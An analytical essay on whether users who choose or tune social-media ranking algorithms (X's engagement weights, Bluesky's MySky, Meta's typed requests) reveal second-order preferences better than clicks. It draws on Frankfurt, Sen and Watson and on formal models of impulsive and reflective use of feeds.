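# Choosing a ranking algorithm as an expression of second-order preferences

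## What users choose when they choose a ranking algorithm

A ranking algorithm decides which items a person sees on a platform and in what order. Large platforms need one because they hold more than anyone can read. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it began ranking its feed, users missed 70% of the posts in it (cited in Arvind Narayanan, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Most large platforms rank by engagement, meaning actions such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing and watching. They use past engagement to predict what to show next.

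Some services now offer algorithm choice, which lets users pick a ranking algorithm, set its weights or describe the feed they want in words. Supporters often argue that these choices show what users want on reflection, which their clicks fail to capture. Whether this is right depends heavily on what users can change, and therefore on how the ranking works.

### How an engagement-ranked feed works

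Scoring every post on a platform for every user would take far too long, so the system first gathers candidates. This step can be crude because it only selects posts and doesn't order them. On X (formerly Twitter), it yields a few thousand posts per request, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Of these, 50 remain after scoring and the user is shown 35, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of X's public code written with the help of AI.

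For each candidate, a machine-learning model estimates how likely this particular user is to take each of a list of actions: like the post, reply to it, copy its link, report it and so on. X's model makes about sixty such predictions. They rest mostly on how similar users behaved towards similar posts. The system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = w_{\text{like}} \cdot P(\text{like}) + w_{\text{reply}} \cdot P(\text{reply}) + w_{\text{report}} \cdot P(\text{report}) + \dots$$

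The model learns the probabilities from data. The weights come from the company's staff.

X published its working weights in August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press report on the release, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. These weights multiply the chance that a given viewer will take each action, not the number of people who already have. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the score. X's developers added a note to the code to correct the many readers who had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

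The table below scores three posts for a user, Dana. The first score column uses X's weights, and the second changes only the weight on replies, from 5 to 1. The probabilities are invented, and they are high. Narayanan notes that on most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score, reply weight 5 | Score, reply weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
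| Clip of a shouting match | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 0.197 (1st) | 0.037 (3rd) |
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.150 (2nd) | 0.110 (1st) |
| Thread on local housing | 0.08 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.115 (3rd) | 0.055 (2nd) |

The clip's first score is 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.04 − 234 × 0.0001. It ranks first because Dana tends to argue under such clips and X gives replies a high weight. With the lower reply weight it drops to the bottom, although the predictions about Dana are the same in both columns.

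Facebook has made a change of this sort. From 2018 its formula weighted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like. In 2019 the company realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 times that of a like. Comments kept a high weight, so Narayanan suspects that the formula kept rewarding divisive posts, which attract comments. He relied on leaked documents and says he cannot be sure.

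After computing the weighted sum, X's code multiplies the score of an author's second post in a feed by 0.625 and the third by 0.4375, so that one prolific account does not fill the screen. It also takes a quarter off the score of posts from accounts the user does not follow. Other platforms make similar corrections for variety.

Platforms rely on engagement largely because they have so much data on it. By Narayanan's estimate, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos. Platforms ask users for their opinions much less often. According to a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute that proposes "Feed Cards", a kind of product label for feeds, no known platform asks users after each item whether they liked it. Companies instead treat engagement as a proxy for enjoyment.

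### The forms of algorithm choice

The social network Bluesky lets users choose among feeds. In AT Protocol's *MySky* (2026), Jonathan Stray, a UC Berkeley researcher who builds feeds for Bluesky, counts thousands of them. Users could still save and pin feeds in late 2026, as Online Tech Tips' beginner's guide *Bluesky Custom Feeds and Starter Packs* explains. Switching feeds can change the whole ranking procedure, from which posts are considered to the order in which they appear. Outside developers build many of these feeds, which makes them an example of middleware, meaning third-party services that rank or filter a platform's content for users who select them. Graze's *Bluesky Custom Feeds* advertises a tool for making such feeds without code, and claims 6,500 feeds and 12 million users.

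Stray's own MySky, a Bluesky feed, is the clearest current example of a product that lets users set weights. It had more than 60,000 daily users in September 2026 by its builders' count. Some sliders in its settings panel control where posts come from, such as accounts the user follows or posts popular across the network, and others control how the feed ranks them. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) shows the two main ranking sliders, "Engaging" and "Constructive", each set to 0.50. Engaging is the predicted chance that the user will like, share or comment. Constructive is a score for qualities such as reasoned argument, curiosity and respect. A user who turns Constructive down gets something close to a conventional feed, and one who turns Engaging down gets posts ranked mainly by their Constructive score. She can make for herself roughly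 the adjustment made for Dana in the last column of the table.

Facebook announced a feature named Your algorithm on 13 October 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *'Your Algorithm'* (2026). Users can add topics they want to see or explain in their own words what they liked or disliked about a post, and Meta says in *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) that recommendations will respond within the same session. On Threads, another Meta app, users can make a similar request in a public post beginning "Dear Algo". The request lasts three days, and other people can repost it to apply it to their own feeds, according to PhoneArena's *Threads users in the US can now ask Dear Algo*.

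These products give users very different amounts of control over ranking. A Bluesky user can swap one ranking procedure for another, and a MySky user can see the weights she is changing. Facebook adds a user's typed request to the thousands of signals it already collects, in a formula whose weights she can neither see nor set. Researchers have only begun to test how well feeds follow such requests. But even if Facebook follows them perfectly, a user who types a request there chooses much less than one who switches between Bluesky feeds.

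### Kinds of preference

Suppose Dana watches outrage clips most evenings and wishes she did not. At ten at night, she prefers the next clip to a cooking video. This is a first-order preference, a preference for one thing over another. She also has a second-order preference, a preference about which first-order preferences to have or act on. She would rather not want the clips or, if she does want them, not give in. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made such attitudes central to his account of what a person is.

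Her considered preference is what she would choose with enough information, good options and self-control. It can differ from her second-order preference. For example, she may want to be rid of the clips only because a colleague sneered at them, though with more information she would judge them a harmless way to unwind. Her wish is then a sincere second-order preference, but not her considered preference.

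A stated preference is what a person says she wants, and a revealed preference is what an observer infers she wants from what she does. Both terms describe the evidence for a preference, whereas "first-order" and "second-order" describe what the preference is about, so a stated preference need not be second-order. For example, ETV Bharat suggests that Facebook users type "More short cooking videos". If Dana types that, she states a first-order preference, which a few weeks of likes on cooking videos might also have shown. She would be stating a second-order preference if she asked for fewer clips that make her angry, even though she always watches them. Facebook's feature asks people what they want to see more or less of, which probably draws many more requests of the first kind than of the second.

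Picking an algorithm is also behaviour. When Dana switches from a feed of popular videos to MySky, the service records a tap, from which an observer infers that she prefers MySky's ranking. This is a revealed preference about ranking, and most of the doubts about clicks apply to it too. She may have followed a friend's link or misunderstood a slider. She may have picked a feed because it carries *more* outrage clips, in which case her choice expresses the preference she wishes she lacked. If she picks MySky at breakfast and goes back to the popular videos at night, her two revealed preferences conflict, and the behavioural record alone gives no reason to trust the one from breakfast. Trusting it requires a further argument, either about Dana's state of mind at the two times or about how much weight choices between rankings deserve.

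The claim being tested is that people express second-order preferences when they choose a ranking algorithm, and that their choices are therefore a better guide to their considered preferences than their engagement is.

### Four standards for a signal

Engagement and algorithm choice are both alignment signals, meaning observations a system uses as evidence of what its users want it to do. A good signal has low bias and low noise, covers many users and items, and is hard for the platform to influence.

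Collecting more data averages out noise but does not remove bias. If Dana's thumb rests on a video for three seconds by accident, that is noise, and a few hundred later views will outweigh it. Her evenings with the outrage clips introduce bias, and more evenings like them only increase the system's confidence in the wrong estimate. Narayanan argues that feeds trained on what people watch and swipe past depend on quick, automatic reactions, and he gives the example of an angry video that someone enjoys in the moment and regrets later. A Stanford-led study from 2026 found this error on X. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) says that X's main feed "mistakes outrage for interest".

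A signal with less bias can still be the worse guide if there is too little of it. Say that each observation misses Dana's considered preference by a fixed bias *b* plus random noise with variance σ², and that the noise in one observation is independent of the noise in the next. The average of *n* observations then has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With hundreds of thousands of engagement records, the noise term is close to zero and the error is almost entirely *b*². If engagement has a bias of 0.3 on some scale, its error stays near 0.09 however long Dana scrolls. If algorithm choice has a bias of only 0.1 but a noise variance of 1, its error falls below 0.09 at the thirteenth independent choice. These numbers are made up, and real biases are hard to measure because nobody observes considered preferences directly. But a person who picks a feed once and never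 changes it supplies a single observation, and under these assumptions her clicks would be the better guide.

It is hard to say whether engagement or the choice of an algorithm has better coverage. A like is evidence about one post, while the choice of an algorithm bears on every post the algorithm will ever rank, though it gives little detail about any of them. Engagement clearly covers more people, because everyone who opens the app produces some. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* describes the existing controls as limited and underused, but reports signs that at least some users want more of them. Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* flatly predicts, without giving figures, that people will not use Instagram's topic controls. If the people who do use such controls are unusual, their choices will also be a poor guide to what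 everyone else wants.

The last standard matters because a company can shape the evidence it then acts on. It does this with engagement all the time, by deciding what appears and where: people pay more attention to posts near the top of a feed, so clicks partly reflect the earlier ranking. Algorithm choice is open to the same kind of influence, since the company usually writes the menu. Instagram fills in a user's list of topics from her past activity before she edits it, so what looks like an independent statement starts out as a summary of her engagement. When a reporter asked the tool for "posts from people I follow", it returned no results, as Engadget's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (2026) recounts. (Instagram does have a separate feed for followed accounts.)

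A platform can also accept a choice and then ignore or undo it. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes a Facebook user with health anxiety who asked for "less of this" more than 100 times but kept seeing distressing medical posts. It also reports that a Dutch court told Meta to make feeds without profiling easy to reach and persistent. Meta had been switching people back to its own ranking, so an observer who looked only at which feed they were using would have mistaken Meta's decision for theirs.

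Middleware shifts some of this power from the platform to whoever builds the feed. A MySky user who never opens the settings panel gets engagement and constructiveness in equal parts because Stray and his colleagues chose that default.

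## The philosophical argument for trusting the choice over clicks

Much of the case for algorithm choice rests on ideas from the 1970s, when the philosopher Harry Frankfurt and the economist Amartya Sen each argued that people's actions are an incomplete guide to what they want. Étienne Brown, a philosopher at the University of Ottawa, applied both arguments to recommender systems in 2025.

### Three addicts who behave alike

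In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971, reprinted in Gary Watson's 1982 anthology *Free Will*), Frankfurt defines a person's will as the desire that actually moves her to act. A second-order volition is a wish for a particular desire to be her will, not just a wish to have that desire. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients, but still be determined never to take it.

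Frankfurt describes three addicts with the same physical condition, who all take the drug whenever they crave it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain, though he never does. The wanton addict may have the same two desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to bring the craving back if it faded.

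Nobody could tell the three apart by looking at a log of when they took the drug. Dana's viewing history could likewise look the same whether she hated spending her evenings on the outrage clips, had no view about it, or looked forward to it all day.

The addicts do differ in what else they do or would do. The unwilling one tries everything he can think of to quit, while the willing one would work to stay addicted. Likewise, Dana might mute the accounts that post the clips, set a screen-time limit on her phone or switch to a calmer feed. An observer can record these actions too, and they are evidence about her second-order preferences because someone happy with the clips would have less reason to take them. This is probably the best support in Frankfurt's essay for paying attention to algorithm choice.

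The essay doesn't show that second-order preferences are wise, or even that people think about them much. Frankfurt says in a footnote that a person may be capricious and irresponsible in forming them. He also allows that they can conflict and involve self-deception. Dana may want to be someone who follows politics closely and also someone who sleeps well, and a feed that serves both wishes may be hard to find. Other people have the will they want without any struggle, like a kind person who wants to be kind. Such a user's clicks already match her second-order preferences, so her choice of algorithm would add little.

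### A ranking of rankings

Sen attacked revealed preference theory, in which economists start from choices and treat a preference ordering as a formal summary of them, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), he argued that behaviour alone does not settle what people prefer. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he complained that economists give each person a single ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done and describe what he actually does. A man with no use for these distinctions, Sen wrote, "must be a bit of a fool". The designers of a feed ranked purely by engagement take a similar shortcut if they treat predicted clicks as a measure of what is good for the user.

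Sen's alternative was the meta-ranking, which ranks all the possible ways of ordering a set of options. People can use it to express a wish to like vegetarian food more, for example, or to enjoy smoking less.

Dana's three posts from the earlier example can be ordered in six ways. If she would rather have the ordering that the lower reply weight produced than the one that X's own weight produced, her preference has the form

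$$(\text{photo} \succ \text{housing} \succ \text{clip}) \;\succ_{\text{meta}}\; (\text{clip} \succ \text{photo} \succ \text{housing})$$

Picking a ranking algorithm looks a lot like stating part of a meta-ranking, because the algorithm produces an ordering of posts. But Sen's orderings are preferences a person might have, whereas an algorithm's ordering is a list of what she will see. Dana could pick the calmer list and still crave the clips just as much, as a dieter might ask a waiter to take the bread away. Her choice would still express a second-order preference about which desire to act on. But she could also pick the list for reasons unrelated to her desires.

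Sen later went further, arguing in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. For instance, Dana's switch from MySky at breakfast to the popular videos at night need not be a conflict, because she may be following a sensible plan to read in the morning and relax in the evening.

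### Twelve seconds of video

Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that today's recommenders frustrate second-order desires by design, because they rely on signals such as clicks, comments and viewing time, which correlate poorly with those desires. He imagines scrolling past one video, x, and stopping on another, y, for twelve seconds. Both videos were made to catch the eye, but only y succeeded, so the feed will probably show more videos like y. Brown lists six states of mind that fit this one view. The last column of the table extends his example to show what the system would learn if the same thing kept happening.

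| State of mind | Wants more like y? | Effect of many more such views |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoys videos like y and would like more | Yes | The system grows surer of a correct guess |
| y caught the eye; no second-order preference between x and y | No preference | There is no second-order preference to find |
| y caught the eye; thinks it a waste of time and would rather see x | No | The system grows surer of a wrong guess |
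| y caught the eye; thinks both a waste of time and would rather see another kind, z | No | The system grows surer of a wrong guess |
| Wasn't watching; stopped because a spouse was talking | Unknown | The error averages out |
| Hate-watched y | No | The system grows surer of a wrong guess |

Brown concludes that second-order desires cannot be inferred from behavioural data. His example establishes this for a single view, but a platform with years of records can infer somewhat more. Someone who hate-watches may leave furious comments, and someone who enjoys such videos may search for them. But among people who watch quietly, those who wish they didn't are very hard to distinguish from those who are content.

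There is reason to think such regret is common. Nick Schuster and Seth Lazar give the example of clickbait in a 2024 paper that Brown quotes. A reader may be susceptible to clickbait and still have a higher-order preference not to be, because she cares more about being productive, getting accurate information and limiting her screen time than about the gratification that often drives her behaviour.

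Clicks also miss values that concern more than a user's own feed. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models ... Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere*, point out that someone may want online debate to support democracy but have no way to express that by clicking. MySky's "Constructive" slider gives users one way to express something close to it.

### The argument in four premises

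Put together, these ideas give the following argument for trusting algorithm choice over clicks:

1. Clicks do not identify a person's second-order preferences.
2. People choose a ranking algorithm with reflection.
3. The choice is about which of their wants the feed should serve.
4. Second-order preferences deserve more weight than the first-order preferences they conflict with.

If all four hold, an algorithm choice is a better guide than clicks to what a person wants on reflection.

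The premise about clicks is mostly right, but it doesn't by itself favour algorithm choice, because picking a feed is behaviour too. The choice might be more informative than watching twelve seconds of a video because of the reflection behind it, what it is about, or the authority it carries, but each of these reasons is open to dispute.

### How much reflection goes into the choice

Clicks can fail to reflect people's considered preferences. As Lazar and colleagues note, people may underestimate the cumulative harm of outrage, lack a decent alternative, or give in to an impulse.

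Choosing an algorithm mainly helps with self-control, because Dana can open the settings panel when no clip is playing. It helps less if she opens it at ten at night because the calm feed bores her. In *Free Agency* (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson describes desires that affect a person's judgement, so that she thinks their object worth pursuing only while the desire lasts. If Dana's boredom affects her judgement in this way, the feed she chooses may be no more considered than a click.

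People may well have less information when they choose a feed than when they click. Dana has a fair idea of what a clip is like after a few seconds, but she may have to predict months of posts from a new feed's name and one-line description. Her options also depend on whoever wrote the menu. The premise is therefore plausible for people who choose in a calm moment after trying the alternatives, but much less so for someone who accepts a suggested feed while setting up an account.

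Users may also have no settled preference for the choice to express. The psychologist Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviewed evidence that people often form a preference when someone asks for it. In the best-known experiments, people compared a bet with a good chance of a small prize and a bet with a small chance of a large prize. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, so the order of their preferences depended on how the experimenter asked.

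The same could happen with feeds. Dana might turn up a slider with the flattering label "Constructive", but then pick the livelier feed when she compares two samples side by side. Her answer would then depend partly on how the designer posed the question.

Brown accepts that people construct some of their preferences, but doesn't think this makes those preferences worthless. He describes a frustrated lawyer who went into law to please her parents. She might realise she wants to be a painter only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law. The question helps create the desire, but she still needs to know a good deal about herself to arrive at a desire that suits her.

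Whether the reply works depends on what kind of gap the person's preferences had before the question was asked. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes gaps that can be filled in only one way, typically because the person lacks knowledge or hasn't thought enough. Other gaps can be filled in several ways. A good question helps Dana find her answer if there is only one, but if several would do equally well, the wording of the question may determine which one she gives.

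This is at least testable: ask her by slider, by sample feeds and in words, after she has used each feed for a while, and see whether the answers agree. What survives Slovic's objection is a claim about choices that stay stable across different ways of asking. (Clicks don't escape the objection either, since thumbnails and position on the screen shape them too.)

### Choosing a feed as a tool

Someone can choose an algorithm without having any view about her own desires. Dana may open a cooking feed at noon because she has to make lunch. A reporter may subscribe to an outrage feed to find out why readers can't stop reading it. She resembles Frankfurt's doctor, since she may want to feel the feed's pull without wanting to act on it.

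Charles Taylor's essay *Responsibility for Self* (1976), in the same anthology as Frankfurt's, makes the objection harder to dismiss. Taylor distinguishes a "simple weigher", who compares options by how much he wants each, from a "strong evaluator", who also judges some desires to be base or unworthy. A man who struggles with overeating can see the struggle as one between dignity and degradation, or as a matter of cholesterol and being able to climb stairs. Similarly, Dana might lower MySky's "Engaging" slider to the same setting whether her reason is that she thinks the clips degrade her or that she loses an hour's sleep to them.

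So an algorithm choice does not in general *express* a second-order preference. It can still be evidence of one. Suppose that 20 out of 100 users wish they watched fewer outrage clips. Six of the 20 switch to a calmer feed, and so do four of the other 80, out of curiosity or because a friend sent a link. Then six of the ten people who switched have the wish, or 60%, compared with 20% of all users. In general, where *W* is having the wish and *S* is switching,

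$$\frac{P(W \mid S)}{P(\text{not } W \mid S)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(\text{not } W)} \times \frac{P(S \mid W)}{P(S \mid \text{not } W)}$$

The last factor measures how much an observer learns from the switch. Here it is 0.30 divided by 0.05, or 6. If 12 of the other 80 had switched, it would fall to 2, and only a third of those who switched would have the wish. If people who regret the clips watch them as much as people who enjoy them, the factor for watching is 1, and an observer learns nothing about the wish from what they watch.

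These figures are invented, but the calculation also shows how little an observer can learn from people who never switch. In the first version, 14 of the 90 who don't switch have the wish, or about 16%, which is barely below the 20% in the whole group. A platform that treated these users as satisfied would miss more people with the wish than it found among those who switched.

The tool objection is weaker if the aim is to learn people's considered preferences. Wanting more sleep is as good a reason to watch fewer clips as wanting to keep one's dignity. A cook who opens a recipe feed at noon accurately tells the platform what she wants, even though her preference is first-order. For this purpose, the argument doesn't need the premise that the choice is about one's own wants, as long as the choice is careful and informed.

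### Why a higher-order preference should count for more

Watson's objection to Frankfurt is probably the best known. Second-order volitions are themselves desires, so adding one to a conflict only adds another contender. Dana wants the clip, wants to stop, and wants her desire to stop to win. Why should the last of these settle the matter? She could be indifferent to which of her second-order desires wins, just as the wanton addict is indifferent to which of his first-order desires wins. Appealing to a third-order desire just raises the same question again.

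Frankfurt anticipated the regress of ever-higher desires. He replied that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and no further question remains. Watson found this arbitrary if it only meant refusing to go higher. He added that if the decisive commitment is what makes a desire the person's own, then the higher orders are not, because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action.

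In his own account, Watson distinguishes valuing something from merely desiring it. A squash player who is losing badly, for example, may have an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. He sees nothing good in doing so, and the urge gives him no reason at all to do it. In other cases a person values what she desires, but desires it more strongly than that value justifies. Dana's interest in the clips may be like this, if she thinks they are worth ten minutes but watches for two hours. Watson suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends she would say define a good and defensible life, if she were calm and not deceiving herself.

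On this view, people usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and only rarely which of their desires should win. They want a desire to win because they judge the action worth doing. Daniel Hausman, an economist and philosopher, also argues for a simpler account in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (2005). Like Sen, he rejects revealed preference theory, but he would keep a single concept of preference and study the many factors that determine it.

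If Watson is right, the premise about authority has to change. An algorithm choice deserves extra weight when it comes from a judgement about what is worth seeing, not because it is a choice about rankings. This version seems more defensible, but it removes much of what was special about algorithm choice. If Dana thinks about a single video and judges that it was worth her time, that judgement has the same kind of authority as her choice of feed. Choosing a feed has the practical advantage of covering many posts at once.

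The change also makes it harder to tell which choices deserve the weight. Watson says that values differ from other wants in their source or role, which the content of a want does not reveal. A request for fewer celebrity videos might come from a judgement about how to spend an evening or from embarrassment in front of a colleague. People can also value things that aren't serious. Watson points out that people value good food partly because they get hungry, and would think it a loss if they stopped getting hungry. Dana could, on full reflection, value an hour of silly videos because it takes no effort.

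### When impulse is wiser than judgement

In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly uses Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn* to argue that people can act well against their own best judgement. Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery. He has grown up believing that this amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, so he resolves to turn Jim in. When the chance comes he can't do it, and he concludes that he is weak and bad. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit because he has spent enough time with Jim to see him as a fellow human being, and he responds to that even though he could not state it as a reason. In Frankfurt's terms, Huck wants his sense of duty to be his will, and it is good that he fails.

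Suppose a man believes that he ought to read only serious news, and picks a feed to match. He keeps leaving it to watch videos by people with the same illness as him. The videos help him, but he thinks watching them is self-indulgent. His clicks would be a better guide to his interests than the feed he chose.

Watson's partial answer is that an attitude someone holds only because of her upbringing is not one of her values. His example is a person who is still averse to divorce though she sees no justification for staying married. If the man would drop his rule about serious news as soon as he examined it, the rule never expressed his values. Huck's case is harder to answer this way because he thinks the matter over and sincerely sides with the rule.

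Considered preferences explain Huck's case better because they depend on adequate information. If he understood what was wrong with slavery, he would presumably want to help Jim, so his impulse to help was closer to his considered preference than his resolution to turn Jim in. Arpaly's case therefore still leaves a presumption in favour of the reflective choice, though other evidence can overturn it.

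Huck and the unwilling addict look alike to a platform, since both act against their declared judgement. A user who chooses a calm feed and keeps leaving it may be giving in to something she will regret, or she may be finding out that she chose badly. The platform cannot tell which by counting her exits, but it would help to ask her later, once she has had time to think about what she watched.

### Control and chance encounters

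Brown supports giving users more control but sees a drawback. He thinks living authentically requires both acting on desires one endorses and understanding what those desires are. Feeds sometimes help people understand their desires. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a playlist described as "sapphic". If Spotify had always asked what she wanted to hear before suggesting anything, she would probably never have asked for that playlist.

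Beyond the complaint about lost variety, House's case suggests that her recommendations may have reflected something about her before she had formed a second-order preference about it. An algorithm choice made a year earlier could not have expressed that preference.

Brown replies that designers can build controls that keep such encounters possible. A service could keep comparing users with one another and tell them what it finds. For example, it could notify a user that she often engages with posts popular among LGBTQ+ people and offer to show her more. She would then learn something about herself and decide what to do with it.

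The explanation matters because people can draw false conclusions from an opaque feed. In another of Brown's examples, Farah, a progressive Muslim, sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She decides she must be behaving like a conservative and begins to avoid her relatives. But the feed picked the posts mainly because of her neighbourhood.

The worry about losing chance encounters applies more to some controls than to others. A list of approved topics excludes anything the user didn't think to add, but MySky's weights can still let in unfamiliar posts, because one of its sliders brings in posts that are popular across the network. Brown's reply therefore works for controls that still let users see unfamiliar posts. It also requires the service to keep recording what people watch, so that it can show them their viewing patterns.

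## What formal models say about choosing a feed and choosing within it

Frankfurt's three addicts would leave identical logs of their drug use, although only one of them wants to stop. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of a similar problem on a feed. The company in their model cares only about making its users happy, but it goes wrong because it can observe only how long they stay.

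### Two selves and one feed

Kleinberg and colleagues compare scrolling to eating potato chips at a party. A guest may empty the bowl while hoping that the host won't refill it, and a host who takes the empty bowl as a request makes matters worse. In the model, each user has a reflective self, who plans ahead, and an impulsive self, who reacts only to the item on the screen. Four numbers describe her situation:

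- *v* is the average value of an item to her reflective self, as long as she is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could do with the time an item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that her reflective self wants another.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks her impulsive self, so that she goes straight to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

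A session then has two parts. The first lasts until her reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each of these gives her a net value of *v* − *W*. After that she would like to leave, but she can't until an item fails to hook her. On average she sits through another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, and each costs her *W*. The expected value of the session, *S*, and the expected number of items, *T*, are therefore

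$$E[S] = \frac{v - W}{1 - q} - \frac{pW}{1 - p} \qquad\qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1 - q} + \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

Her reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and doesn't if the expected value is negative.

The table applies these formulas to three invented feeds, with *v* = 3 and *W* = 1 throughout.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items she wants | Items she can't resist | Total items | Value to her |
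|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |

Both changes to the original feed raise the average session from 9 items to 14. One nearly triples the session's value to the user, and the other removes most of that value. More data on session lengths would not help the company tell the changes apart, because swapping *p* and *q* leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged.

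If the company keeps making the third feed more moreish, engagement rises until *p* reaches about 0.91, when the average session is 15 items long and worth nothing to her. Any further increase makes her quit altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues think this could explain why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

If funnier videos are both better and harder to stop watching, engagement and value may rise together for a while before diverging. Engagement can also be a poor guide to value even without impulse. Suppose *p* is zero and Dana needs to fix a tap. A tutorial of two videos worth 5 each gives her a net value of 8. One that spreads the same advice over five videos worth 2 each gets more engagement but gives her a net value of only 5.

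In the model, whenever the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best available feed, it is either more moreish or holds her interest longer with items of lower value. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement serves her nearly as well as maximising value. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely refill.

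So a company that knows only how long people stay can't tell which kind of content it has. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) has a similar limit. It estimates how much extra viewing Netflix's recommendations produce but makes no precise claims about consumer welfare, because the mechanisms behind people's choices can have different welfare interpretations.

If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, the content is probably moreish. Survey answers are much scarcer than clicks, but a company could use them to check whether people feel better or worse after long sessions. In the model, value always falls with session length if *p* is greater than *q* and *v* is less than twice *W*. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest watching how many people choose to add break reminders to their feeds. If that number grows as the company optimises for engagement, the extra engagement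 is probably harming users in some way. This is the closest they come to algorithm choice, since a user who adds breaks is changing her feed in advance.

### What choosing the feed would add

Kleinberg and colleagues don't model a menu of feeds, but it is easy to add one. Suppose Dana's reflective self chooses between the two 14-item feeds in the table before she starts. She picks the one worth 16 over the one worth 1. This single choice distinguishes the feeds, which no amount of session data could do. As before, this holds only if she knows what the feeds are like and chooses in a calm moment.

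Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual preferences, so their model can't show that the reflective self deserves to be trusted. Someone who shares Arpaly's doubts about Huck Finn's conscience would reject that assumption.

Giving people more choice can also backfire if the choice comes at the wrong moment. In an extension of the model, the user picks her next video from several thumbnails. More thumbnails give her reflective self better options, but each one is another chance to tempt her impulsive self. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

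$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^5 \approx 0.67$$

A company that chooses how many thumbnails to show by testing for engagement will therefore tend to show more than is good for the user, although Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case in which it shows too few. A menu that illustrates each feed with its most popular clip might cause the same problem.

Choosing a feed from someone other than the platform also helps little if that feed relies on the same evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a browser plugin that re-ranks posts for the user. If it has only her past activity to work from, it will also end up favouring whatever engages her most. Even if its developers have better intentions than the platform, middleware needs some other source of information about users, such as MySky's score for constructive posts.

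### Steering a feed with clicks

Dana might try to get what she wants from the existing feed by refusing the clips. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, modelled how hard this is. In this model, the reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self determines for how long. The algorithm recommends whatever it predicts will hold people longest.

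When Dana refuses a clip, she gives up whatever she would have got from it in return for better recommendations later. So she will refuse only if she looks far enough ahead. Suppose a news report is worth 5 to her and a clip 4, and that so many other users like the clips that the algorithm shows them by default. The number of interactions she needs to take into account is then

$$\frac{r_{\text{report}}}{r_{\text{report}} - r_{\text{clip}}} = \frac{5}{5 - 4} = 5$$

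If the clip were worth 4.5, the number would double to 10. People who look less far ahead will watch every clip, and the algorithm will keep showing them more.

Shirali then adds a button that takes a little effort to press and gives the user no direct benefit. She can use it only to signal to the algorithm what kind of user she is. If the effort of pressing it is 0.5 and clips hold Dana's attention twice as long as reports, the horizon she needs falls from 5 interactions to 3.5, because she no longer has to refuse every clip and can watch just under half of them.

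Choosing an algorithm could serve the same purpose as the button. But in Shirali's model, the button works only because Dana's behaviour is consistent with it. Once the algorithm has identified her, it predicts that she will turn down enough clips for reports to hold her longer overall. If she pressed the button and then watched every clip, an algorithm that maximises engagement would keep showing them. A typed request on a platform that still ranks purely by engagement would have the same weakness, but switching to a feed with a different objective would not.

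### Choosing what will be on the menu

Economists studied how people make choices in anticipation of temptation long before anyone applied this work to feeds. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) describes a person who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning but knows she will crave a hamburger by noon. She may choose a vegetarian restaurant so that a hamburger isn't an option. In this theory, people have preferences over whole menus as well as over the items on them.

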